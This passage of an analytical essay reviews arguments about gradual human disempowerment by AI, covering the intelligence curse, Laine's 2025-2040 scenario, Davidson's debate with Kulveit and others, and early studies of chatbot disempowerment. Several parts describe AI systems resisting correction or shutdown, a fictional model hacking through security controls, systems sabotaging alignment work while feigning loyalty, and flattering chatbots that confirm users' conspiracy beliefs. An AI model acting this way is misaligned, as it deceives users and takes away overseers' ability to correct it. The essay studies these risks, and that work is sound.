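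Drago and Laine partly answer this with an example from a study of how technology shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Technology does upset old elites, but ordinary people gained from iron because it made them more useful, whereas AGI would make them less useful.

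### Why the state loses interest

The change would show up in government budgets. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when other countries depend on AI companies for a similar share of their revenue. Anyone could check that share every year, although Norway shows that a high share doesn't prove a government neglects its people.

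A common reply is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine agree that parents will want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone will have a reason to fund the schools. States pay for education largely because educated workers produce more, and parents without an income can't pay for it themselves.

The economy could also continue without ordinary customers. Companies and states would trade land, energy, chips and robots with one another, and production would serve whatever the owners wanted, such as security, pleasure or a colony on Mars.

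People without economic value could still threaten to revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-serving autocrats and similar resource income per person. But between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to how much rulers feared an uprising. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to remove that fear, so they consider democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse.

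### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Some people would put dangerous AI under a single authority. Drago and Laine think this would probably bring on the curse, because the authority would control both the technology and most of the economy. They want to make centralisation unnecessary by averting catastrophes in other ways, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and rewriting insecure software.

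They would then **diffuse** AI. In the short term, developers would build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. Later, each person would have an AI system trained in detail on their judgement and knowledge. It would earn money for them, and the state would tax their income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, sitting on company boards or serving as top executives.

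Finally, they would **democratise** institutions through campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and legislatures. Governments should also prepare to share the proceeds of automation, perhaps through a public fund that owns part of the automated companies, or a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that making people more productive won't work forever. A personal AI system brings in extra income only while its user has useful knowledge that other AI systems lack, or owns something scarce, such as data. Once users no longer have such knowledge, the scheme mostly spreads ownership, and it has to withstand the same political pressures as any other redistribution.

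In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals for sharing wealth with everyone, but set aside how the state would raise the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues' argument raises a difficulty for any such redistribution scheme, because a government that no longer needs its citizens could refuse to adopt it or later drop it.

Drago has since tried to put the second remedy into practice. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Luke Drago* that he co-founded Workshop Labs to build AI models aligned with individual users, and that the company recently joined Thinking Machines, another AI developer. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he discussed how centralised approaches to AI safety conflict with democratisation.

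Laine's later comments were mostly about what readers had misunderstood. Scott Alexander's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, takes the essay to be about wealth inequality, which would freeze because everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return. Laine added a note saying that his main concern was that society would have less reason to care about people at all. About a year after publishing the essay, he wrote that he should have stressed that he did not want readers to accumulate money. He also said he did not know how far modern institutions treat people well because doing so helped them outcompete other institutions. His argument depends heavily on the answer, because institutions that treat people well mainly for other reasons, such as moral conviction, might continue to do so after it stops giving them an advantage.

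### Laine's story of 2025 to 2040

Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is a detailed scenario that he and Drago treat as roughly their median expectation.

In the story, companies almost stop hiring new software engineers in 2026. Few politicians care, because those affected are a small group of young graduates who seldom vote. By 2027, some politicians privately realise that a falling population would no longer harm the national interest. The European Union passes a law in 2028 that requires human involvement in many corporate and government tasks. By about 2030, OpenAI has got rid of almost all its human employees, and office workers in rich countries hold a few meetings, approve decisions AI systems have already made and spend much of the day chatting.

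Robots follow, and in 2033 the United States passes a law that reserves consumer robot services for licensed local businesses. A man in Prescott, Arizona, might borrow money from the government, buy ten plumbing robots and hire them out to his neighbours. The robots do the plumbing and an AI system does the accounts, but he can call himself a small-business owner. Well-connected families soon obtain most of the licences.

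By 2034, the US military has hundreds of millions of small drones and millions of robot soldiers. China is converting most of its armed forces to AI so that a mutiny cannot threaten the Communist Party. In many poorer countries, rulers keep the robots' earnings for themselves, and drones and surveillance make rebellion hopeless. North Korea lets much of its population starve and sterilises the rest, except about 10,000 senior officials.

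The Chinese leadership responds by choosing principles for its own rule. It promises to keep at least a billion Han Chinese alive, free to have children and living on the equivalent of about $40,000 a year. In 2036, atrocities in Venezuela outrage the American public, and the president removes the regime at the press of a button. A year later, American and Chinese missiles are already flying towards each other's factories on Mars when AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries.

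By 2040, robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people, up from about one billion in 2035, and manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level. Nearly all Americans are reasonably well off and doctors can cure every disease, but billions of people elsewhere are still poor. Governments struggle to justify spending even 1% of their resources on people.

### The people who stop sharing

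Humans make the decisive choices in most of this scenario. In the North Korean case, a ruler decides to starve people, and the machines ensure that nobody can prevent it. In a richer country, the decision could be as small as a finance minister leaving a basic income unchanged while the price of land doubles. Citizens might object, but they could no longer strike, mutiny or withhold much tax.

How badly this goes depends on how generous the people in charge are, and generosity could cost them very little of their wealth. Laine calculates that American billionaires could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 by spending 1% of their wealth, once that wealth had doubled 16 times. This is about 65,000-fold growth, which would take 16 years at one doubling a year. A small group of moderately kind owners could then end material poverty, but everyone else would still have no say in whether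 they did.

In the discussion of the scenario, Laine argued that the political elite's self-image does more than anything else to protect people. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilisation. He compared this to Britain in the 1700s, where, according to the historian Christopher Brown, early opposition to slavery came more from Britons' idea of themselves as a free people than from concern for the slaves. The example shows that powerful people sometimes help those who can't reward them, but that this can take a long time.

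One reader suggested asking governments now for a formal promise not to discard citizens who produce nothing, reasoning that well-aligned AI systems might uphold a constitution better than the average president would. Whether they would uphold it depends on whom they obey. If they take orders from the president, the promise lasts only as long as the president wants. If they put the constitution first, they would have to refuse an unlawful order, and developers who had removed every tendency to refuse would also have removed this protection.

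Until the late 2030s, this is a power concentration scenario. Drago and Laine mostly write about the "vast majority" of people and expect the powerful to remain human "at least for a while". Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that the intelligence curse could lead to rule by a few, but doubts that those few would also lose control unless their AI systems were misaligned.

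### Whether the owners stay in charge

In Laine's last chapter, AI systems make effectively all decisions after 2040, even where their official role is only to advise. A few people still own everything on paper, but they no longer understand the process, and they have no reason to stop it because they see their wealth and power growing. The ban on AI ownership that Drago and Laine propose would not prevent this, because the legal owners in the story are already human.

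All this happens even though the AI systems do what people ask. In the scenario, researchers in 2025 are alarmed by signs that models resist changes to their goals. By 2027, they can choose in training whether a model will accept such changes. The fictional Anthropic then develops a model called Claude Epic. In experiments, its researchers take a model so determined to write a sad novel that it hacks through security controls. They alter its internals, and it becomes equally determined to write a happy novel. Many people conclude that alignment "is not going to be an issue", and Anthropic gradually loosens its strict controls, partly because of commercial pressure.

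One reader complained that this amounts to declaring the problem solved. The reader worried that models may soon recognise such tests, in which case a training method that produces good results may only have taught them to pass. Laine includes a version of this doubt in the story itself, where misalignment is either absent or under control around 2030, but people who expect a treacherous turn are not reassured.

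Even if the method works in 2027, the story gives reasons to doubt that owners could still correct their systems in 2040:

- The method can also produce models that refuse correction. An owner might choose this deliberately, for instance to stop a thief from retraining a stolen model.
- From 2029, OpenAI releases a new version every day, and individual agents learn from their own memories. Tests of Claude Epic would say little about systems that other AI systems designed ten years later.
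- Somebody has to notice that a correction is needed. Models' written reasoning has become hard to read, and most of the engineers who might have studied it lost their jobs long ago.

Laine doesn't describe anyone attempting such a correction in 2040, but he says that in some places AI bureaucracies have "taken on a life of their own" and that people probably couldn't dismantle them if they tried. This could mean several things. Suppose a European government orders the AI systems that manage its citizens' benefits to shut down. In the story, nearly everyone in the EU lives on such payments by 2036, and the rules are too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. If the systems refuse, they are no longer obedient. If they comply, the payments stop, and the government may have to switch the systems back on within a week. People would then be past the point of no return even though every system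 had obeyed. Alternatively, each system may answer to a different office, so that nobody has the authority to shut them all down.

Laine's most developed explanation is competition. When a thousand people give orders to a thousand obedient AI systems, some orders bring more power than others, and the people who gain power can do more in the next round. Over many rounds, the world comes to reflect whatever spreads fastest, and human wishes change the result only slightly.

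A reader replied that keeping one's values would cost so little in such a rich economy that even fierce competition would not erode them. Christiano had made a similar argument about reinvestment. Laine called this a good point but said that more intelligence would also make competition tighter. He thought there were plausible arguments for both ruthless competition and a permanently frozen order.

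His own story makes the second look more likely. By 2037, two governments dominate the world, and their AI diplomats can settle the ownership of the planets while missiles are in flight. Governments capable of that could surely agree to reserve a small share of their output for people and keep some decisions for themselves. Another reader asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were fully helpful, which is close to Shulman's point about honest AI advisers. The ending follows only if leaders stop asking for such advice or their advisers give it badly.

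Claim (a), that no AI system chooses to resist, therefore holds in the story unless the bureaucracies refuse to shut down. Claim (b), that no single event settles the outcome, is true of the slow drift at the top but not of North Korea, where one ruler's decision settles it for millions of people. Claim (c), that defection never becomes able to succeed, fails by the mid-2030s at the latest, because by then robots have replaced many of the soldiers who could have stopped them. It fails for the same reason in Kulveit and colleagues' account.

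## Davidson's scenario of misaligned AI that never seeks power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that the powerful would lose control along with everyone else. He posted the piece as rough notes in 2025, after spending a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. His main claim is that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, with some people still in charge.

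Davidson knew of no gradual disempowerment scenario that disempowers everyone without misalignment and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. He accepted that everyone could lose control even if developers solved technical alignment, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

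David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, objected that this sets too high a standard, because a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary. Krueger also thought that the phrase "relies on misalignment" excludes very little, since today's AI systems aren't aligned either.

Davidson does see something new in the case of intermediate misalignment, where AI keeps serving people imperfectly but does not seek power over them. He wrote a more explicit scenario for this case than the paper he was criticising contains.

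### What counts as aligned

Kulveit replied that the disagreement depends partly on what "aligned" means. He had in mind AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks people could lose control to such systems. If "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection, he would agree with Davidson. Davidson answered that even AI meeting Kulveit's lower standard would leave him much less worried.

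Philosophers also disagree about how to define the word. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes one definition based on an AI system's goals and another, by Carlsmith, based on its behaviour. The paper uses a stronger notion, "catastrophic underweighting", for arguments about catastrophic disempowerment. It means that an AI system gives far less weight than it should to avoiding some kinds of human disempowerment.

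Suppose a ministry's AI system answers every question honestly and cuts costs as instructed, but gives no weight to whether officials could still run the ministry without it. The system is aligned by Kulveit's standard but may be misaligned by the stronger one. Davidson and Kulveit could therefore agree about everything the system does and still disagree about whether it is misaligned. However misalignment is defined, they also disagree about whether people with money, votes and honest advice would let such systems take over everything.

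### Who owns the machines

Kulveit and colleagues reason that people will lose influence over the economy when they stop earning wages. Davidson replies that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, companies can keep making more chips and running more copies, so competition may push those wages down to the cost of the computers and leave the systems nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

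Competition doesn't require anyone to give AI systems property, either. An owner can let them run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. Most people own little capital, so wealth would become very concentrated, but humans would still own it.

In the discussion under the post, Kulveit answered that people would have to invest successfully in an economy that was changing radically. He pointed to Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares people living off an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics at a time when new industries needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force. Millidge gives five reasons to expect something similar:

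- The valuable kind of capital changes. Aristocrats held farmland, while the new fortunes came from factories.
- Nobody can buy a share of everything. Most growth happens in new firms, and some of these need so little money that outsiders never get to invest.
- Investors can't tell in advance what a new kind of business is worth. They therefore charge too little for their capital, and whoever runs the business keeps the difference.
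- Small losses compound. If the original owners lose even 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, their share keeps shrinking.
- Managers know much more about a company than its shareholders, who can usually prevent only the worst abuses.

At 1% a round, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents capture less than half of new value, so a few rounds could be enough. But the calculation assumes that wealth moves in only one direction. If a tax returned 5% of the newcomers' share to the original owners each round, the owners' share would settle at five sixths. So the argument needs a further reason why governments would not levy such a tax.

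The historical comparison is also weak because the aristocrats lost ground to other people. Millidge's first three reasons explain how wealth moves from old owners to new ones, but AI systems will be the new owners only if they can own things. Otherwise the winners are human founders, and the result is power concentration, as Davidson says.

The last reason, unlike the others, doesn't require AI systems to own anything. If AI managers make every decision in businesses that shareholders can't follow, the shareholders may pass the point of no return long before they lose their shares. Whether that harms them depends on the managers. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on LessWrong argued that people would not have this problem if alignment were strong and cheap. The reader compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who owned a share of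 the capital also had an equal share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Another reader remarked that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and a third replied that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning class still lives that way.

Millidge expects people to live much better than today while their share of the economy shrinks, which is relative disempowerment. To prevent even that, he would stop AI systems from becoming independent populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

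Small investors have a more immediate problem. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. A commenter replied that the same rules would keep out most AI systems. Davidson concluded that such rules favour the people who are allowed to invest. Past returns fit this conclusion. Philip Trammell's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. If AI gave everyone equally good advice, large endowments would lose the advantage of better managers but might keep their wider choice of investments.

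### Whether property would stay safe

Kulveit also replied that ownership depends on the state. In his later essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he writes that a property right often amounts to a row in a database that a government or company runs. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, when property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

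Trammell and Ho describe one way to give people a stronger hold on their property. Each citizen would own some valuable machinery and have a device that could redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. This would restore something like the power to strike, which the lorry drivers lost when their firms automated. Trammell and Ho admit that their idea may sound cartoonish and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They also think it may be too fatalistic to assume that rich owners would stop paying for everyone else.

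Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, proposes almost the opposite of Millidge's remedy. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AI systems that own property would have a reason to respect everyone else's. The property in Alaska is worth roughly a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and take it. One reason they don't is that each might be next. Similarly, an AI system that expected newer models to make it obsolete would not want to set a precedent for the strong to rob owners who no longer produce anything.

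The programme's host, Daniel Filan, doubted that people would benefit from this, because AI systems could agree to protect only those who still do useful work and might be able to upgrade themselves so that they always stayed useful. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too. His proposal is meant to protect people even after AI systems could take everything they own, but it works only if enough of those systems expect to become useless one day.

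### Consumers and officials

Davidson accepts that harmful ideologies could spread more easily once nobody needed people's work. But if people still had most of the money, AI systems would have to make what people wanted to buy. Some people would get hooked on manipulative entertainment, as some already do. They would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

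Kulveit thought this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but, he said, influence what Elon Musk thinks. In *Post-AGI Economics*, he compares people to a five-year-old who would not be in charge of the household even with a large allowance, since the parents can often change what the child wants just by pointing out consequences.

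Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Duvenaud replied that people already publish clickbait for money and would tell their AI systems to do the same. Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that AI would make good content so cheap that groups with only 1% of the funding might produce content nearly as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose whichever they preferred. This seems plausible for entertainment, but it helps less if earlier content has changed what people prefer.

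On the state, Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could lose power. Like Shulman, he expects that if alignment works, honest AI advisers would warn them in time to reach an agreement. Because they deal with one another repeatedly, each can also punish the others for cheating. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI delegates compete, then collect whatever the delegates win.

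Kulveit rejected the idea that a few dozen people control countries and companies. In his view, a leader is often more like a servant of the institution, and holding office doesn't guarantee real power, as the British monarchy shows. He saw two possibilities for a government's AI systems. If they served the government as an institution, officials would end up signing whatever came to them. If they served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight.

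Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals, or why systems loyal to the state would not pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit cannot easily answer the second question unless the institution's real aims differ from its official ones. That may well be true of many institutions, but the argument then depends on which aims the systems learned to serve.

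Krueger thought leaders might give up power knowingly. A ruler could accept a deal that offers a hundred years of wealth and influence, after which an AI system takes unrestricted control of their domain. Rivals would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. Cooperation might also fail because there is no obviously right way to divide the gains. Davidson suspected this scenario still involved misalignment, since a ruler with a loyal AI system could hand power to that system instead. Krueger denied this, but said his real objection was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI. In that case, developers could know how to align AI and still not do it.

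### Davidson's own best version

After making these objections, Davidson tried to build the strongest scenario he could in which everyone loses power and no AI system seeks it. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI developers operate across the United States, China, the European Union and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller companies sell adapted versions of their models.

In this scenario, misaligned systems give their users a large competitive advantage. To compete, a firm has to deploy a superintelligent system that passes on a tiny share of the value it creates and keeps more than 99% for whatever it wants. The firm can still benefit. Suppose it makes £1 million with an obedient but mediocre system. A better but misaligned system creates £1 billion and passes on half a percent, or £5 million. The firm makes five times as much and gains on every competitor, while £995 million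 goes to something no human values. Once every firm makes the same choice, none of them has an advantage over the others, and most of the value they create is still wasted.

People's beliefs adapt to what they are doing. Someone whose AI system wants to make paperclips might say that could be a good use of resources, and ask who they are to judge. Campaigns for AI rights attract support, and so does successionism, the view that it is good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity in power. People also stop caring about what happens twenty years from now.

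Hardly anyone wants to hear the truth about this from their AI system, so companies sell systems that flatter their users and play down the danger. Developers stop studying what people are losing, because the results make them look bad. Rigorous studies show that the popular systems give worse judgements, but most people treat the studies as an attack on their status. A sensible minority keeps investing, but its share shrinks. Its members are less keen to start AI companies, and those who start them gradually change their views to justify their work.

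Leaders don't stop the process, for several reasons:

- There are hundreds of them in companies and governments, many of whom despise one another too much to accept even a deal that would benefit both sides.
- They aren't going to die. Humanity is losing what it could have done with the resources of the universe, which matters little to their own comfort.
- A binding agreement might require handing military power to AI, and people are still wary of that.
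- Before one country's AI system can trust another's promise, it has to inspect how developers trained the other system. The second country refuses because it hasn't been able to inspect the first system either, and suspects it of spying.

Davidson found it harder to believe that everyone would die. People would probably see that coming and try hard to prevent it, unless decades of cultural change had made successionism popular or led them to deny the danger.

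Davidson describes the scenario as "misalignment but not power-seeking" and considers it coherent and interesting, but not likely. He was closer to thinking that it might be plausible than to being convinced that it is. He expects fewer people to hold power than the scenario assumes, which would make agreement easier. He also doubts that culture would change so much, because big cultural changes often happen as older people die, and in this future they would live on. Duvenaud answered that old people usually lose influence long before they die, when they stop working and drift out of touch.

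Davidson then considered a version in which developers have solved alignment but nobody sells truthful AI, because customers, companies and states all prefer flattery. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, though he still did not rate it a large danger. An AI system has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and this truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. A company's staff would also want at least one honest system for their own use.

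The main scenario needs unusual AI systems, which want things enough to spend 99% of what they produce on them, but not enough to resist if people want those resources back. By the usual definition, taking resources beyond what a task allows is power-seeking, so the systems avoid power-seeking only because their owners have agreed to this spending. Claim (a), that no AI system chooses to resist, therefore holds as long as the owners keep agreeing. If they changed their minds, people would regain a great deal if the systems gave way, but the scenario would become one of defection if the systems refused.

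### Whether mild misalignment can last

Intermediate misalignment would have to last for years while millions of AI systems could be working to remove it. Davidson supposes that these systems are superintelligent and think more than 100 times as fast as people, so a million of them would do more than 100 million years of human thinking in a year. He therefore expects AI to move away from intermediate misalignment in one of two directions.

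If the systems are aligned enough to make some progress on alignment, they will help build better-aligned successors, which will make faster progress. If they are too misaligned for that, the research will stall. The obvious reason people wouldn't notice the stall is that the systems are sabotaging the work and pretending to be loyal, which is the standard takeover story. Shulman raised a similar objection to Christiano in 2019.

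A third possibility is that the systems neither help nor sabotage. They care about earning a good score on each task and don't mind if people find a better way to check their work. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this and try again, though he allows that it might persist.

The feedback argument also assumes that alignment doesn't become harder as AI improves. Suppose each generation of systems fixes half the serious flaws it inherits, but the next generation's more complicated work adds ten new ones. Starting from 100, the total falls to 60, then 40, then 30, and eventually settles at 20. Some misalignment remains permanently, even though every generation does useful alignment research. Davidson mentions this possibility and adds that the share of the economy devoted to this research might shrink if people lost interest in it.

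Krueger's point about performance is another reason misalignment could last. Even if alignment research succeeds completely, customers may still buy a misaligned system if the aligned one costs twice as much to run. More research might lower that cost, but only if someone is willing to fund it.

People also have to recognise progress. An AI system that has learned to please its users might sincerely try to improve its successor by making it more pleasing. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper suggested that developers could build powerful systems that seem perfectly aligned because their flaws show only over long periods. If people believed they had solved alignment, they wouldn't set a million researchers to work on it.

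These replies show that intermediate misalignment could last, but not that it would. Davidson's argument is strongest where results are easy to check, but his scenario describes slow changes in culture and institutions, where the argument is weakest.

### Whether one loyal AI system each would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a similar objection to the paper a few months earlier. He doubted that people would lose control if each AI system followed its designers' intentions and making it do so took few resources. He cited Kosoy's and Christiano's replies to Critch. He was more worried that some people would use AI to seize power from others.

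Greenblatt's argument doesn't need everyone to cooperate, because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power. They would ask their AI systems whether a planned change threatened it, and reject the change if it did. Keeping people alive would also be cheap. He estimated that feeding everyone now costs about 1% of the world's output, and that share would shrink in a larger economy. When another commenter objected that people want more than food, Greenblatt agreed that the situation might be very unpleasant for most people. He was claiming only that some humans would remain in control.

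Kulveit questioned who would be asking the AI systems, since he expected most of them to serve institutions rather than individual people. He imagined someone asking a wise and harmless AI system about gradual disempowerment. The system confirms the danger and says that the government needs massive reform. But it can't explain how to achieve this because government-aligned systems supervise it, so it offers some mental health advice instead.

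Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people would ask the right questions. He proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that only satisfies people's preferences can't make them wiser than they are. Suppose that early in a pandemic, half of all officials ask their AI systems how to make testing legal, and half ask how to follow the existing rules without embarrassment. Testing may well stay illegal, even though every system has done what its user wanted. A developer could build AI that pushes people towards wiser choices, but it would be steering its users rather than obeying them.

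Krueger illustrated the argument about competition with a simple model. Two groups each ask an AI system to make them as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and the more powerful group then survives. One group adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. Krueger predicted that the group without this condition would win, but that its members would no longer be in power.

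Greenblatt asked why only one group should survive, and whether meeting the condition would make a group lose power once or repeatedly. A group that gives up 10% of its power once still has 90%. If it gives up 10% of what remains every year, it has less than a tenth left after 22 years. Greenblatt expected a single loss, because a group could build a loyal AI representative and then let it compete freely. Krueger expected the losses to continue, partly because checking that each new system is loyal would always take substantial resources. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to settle this, and the outcome depends on it more than on any other assumption they disputed.

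Duvenaud was less certain than his co-authors. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's article on the paper, he said that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve important problems of cooperation. He gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, but the cleverest might also compete to be the first to commit to threats they can't withdraw, while the weaker ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing treaty because they fear it will eventually leave them with nothing. Duvenaud thought the open question was whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

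He also compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who work honestly for them. Other humans in the city have no duty to the monkeys, and many don't care about them at all. These humans earn more and keep bidding for the land. The representatives become a small, weak interest group, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest and go broke paying rent. Greenblatt could accept this example and say that it assumes some powerful agents have no human owner to serve.

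### Waiting until the problem appears

Davidson also argues that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A slow process gives people time to see what is going wrong, and they will understand it much better than anyone does today and have more capable AI to help deal with it. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone were about to lose everything. In an AI takeover or a coup, people may recognise the threat too late to respond, and powerful opponents will be trying to stop them.

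In a comparison that supports Mowshowitz, a commenter on his article described a hypothetical small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and weakening democracies of 2020 and had $100 million a year to spend. It is hard to say what the group should have done, since people in 2020 could see these problems and still did not solve them.

The same comparison also counts against waiting, because seeing the problems in 2020 was not enough. Krueger believes the process has already begun with the race between AI companies, in which companies and states put being first ahead of being careful. In Davidson's scenario, anyone who wants to can see what is happening, but by then most people have a stake in denying it. Work that depends on knowing what the AI systems will be like can reasonably wait, but keeping people able to run things without those systems can't, because people lose the skills while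 everything still seems to be going well.

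## What studies of delegation and of AI agents show so far

No study measures loss of control over a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson, Laine and the others describe possible futures, but researchers have begun to test assumptions that these accounts share. One is that people let AI decide things for them even when this may not serve them well. Another is that AI systems can do harm together even if none of them rebels. Researchers also have some evidence on whether training produces misaligned systems that don't want power.

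### People who let a chatbot decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

One definition of disempowerment concerns a single person in a single situation. People are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone wants to comment on a plan to clear a local forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting development first when they care more about the forest, or write a comment for them that doesn't express what they think. Losing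 a skill doesn't count by itself, so people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are not disempowered in this sense.

Transcripts rarely show what people value or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts the two as agreeing even when one rating is "moderate" and the other is "severe".

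| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health, or about society and culture | about 5% each |
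| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |
| Signs that someone had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |

In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed people's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, people sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and some regretted it immediately. Such cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

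Sharma and colleagues tracked how the rates changed by rating more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. People were bringing more personal matters to Claude, but this doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within personal topics. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from the new models Anthropic released at about that time, from users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or from a change in who left ratings.

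Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had visibly adopted distorted beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases.

This bears on Davidson's expectation that people hooked on manipulative AI would visibly do badly and that others would learn from them. People can learn from sending a message they regret, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be quite satisfied with the chatbot that confirmed it.

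AI companies often train chatbots on what people prefer, so these ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. On 360 artificial prompts, picking the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

Sharma and colleagues describe a possible link between their findings and the gradual accounts. They expect people to compete with others who use AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If these human-AI teams are more efficient, they could outcompete people working without AI even if their work expresses human values less well, and important economic and cultural work would drift away from what people want.

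They also say that gradual disempowerment is more permanent and structural than anything they measured, and that it could happen with or without situational disempowerment. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, could lose his influence without being confused about the facts or his own values. The low rate of severe cases is therefore weak evidence against the gradual accounts, and the rising trend is weak evidence for them. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, with each conversation analyzed separately.

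### Workers who supervise AI

In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) of MIT studied how more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. The researchers interviewed workers, managers and the people developing the tools.

In the jobs studied, workers were moving from doing a task to supervising it. For example, some customer service representatives now oversee a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers. Machinists went through a similar change when computers began to control their mills. Some companies also used AI to predict what their experts would say, based on the experts' past work. This saves time, but an expert whom nobody consults has fewer chances to object to a bad plan, which is a small loss of the implicit control Kulveit and colleagues describe.

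Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some tools let people do a task with less knowledge, while others required at least as much expertise as before. Companies also used AI in very different ways, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of freedom in how it changes jobs. They criticise treating AI like a hurricane, which companies can prepare for but not influence.

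This counts against the idea that competition already forces every firm to do the same thing. But the chief executive of Hammer Co. also had a choice until a competitor bought the bots. To test whether competition removes that choice, researchers would have to follow companies for years and see whether the ones that keep people in charge lose business. Most of the early experiments Armstrong and Shah describe had not yet put firms under that kind of pressure.

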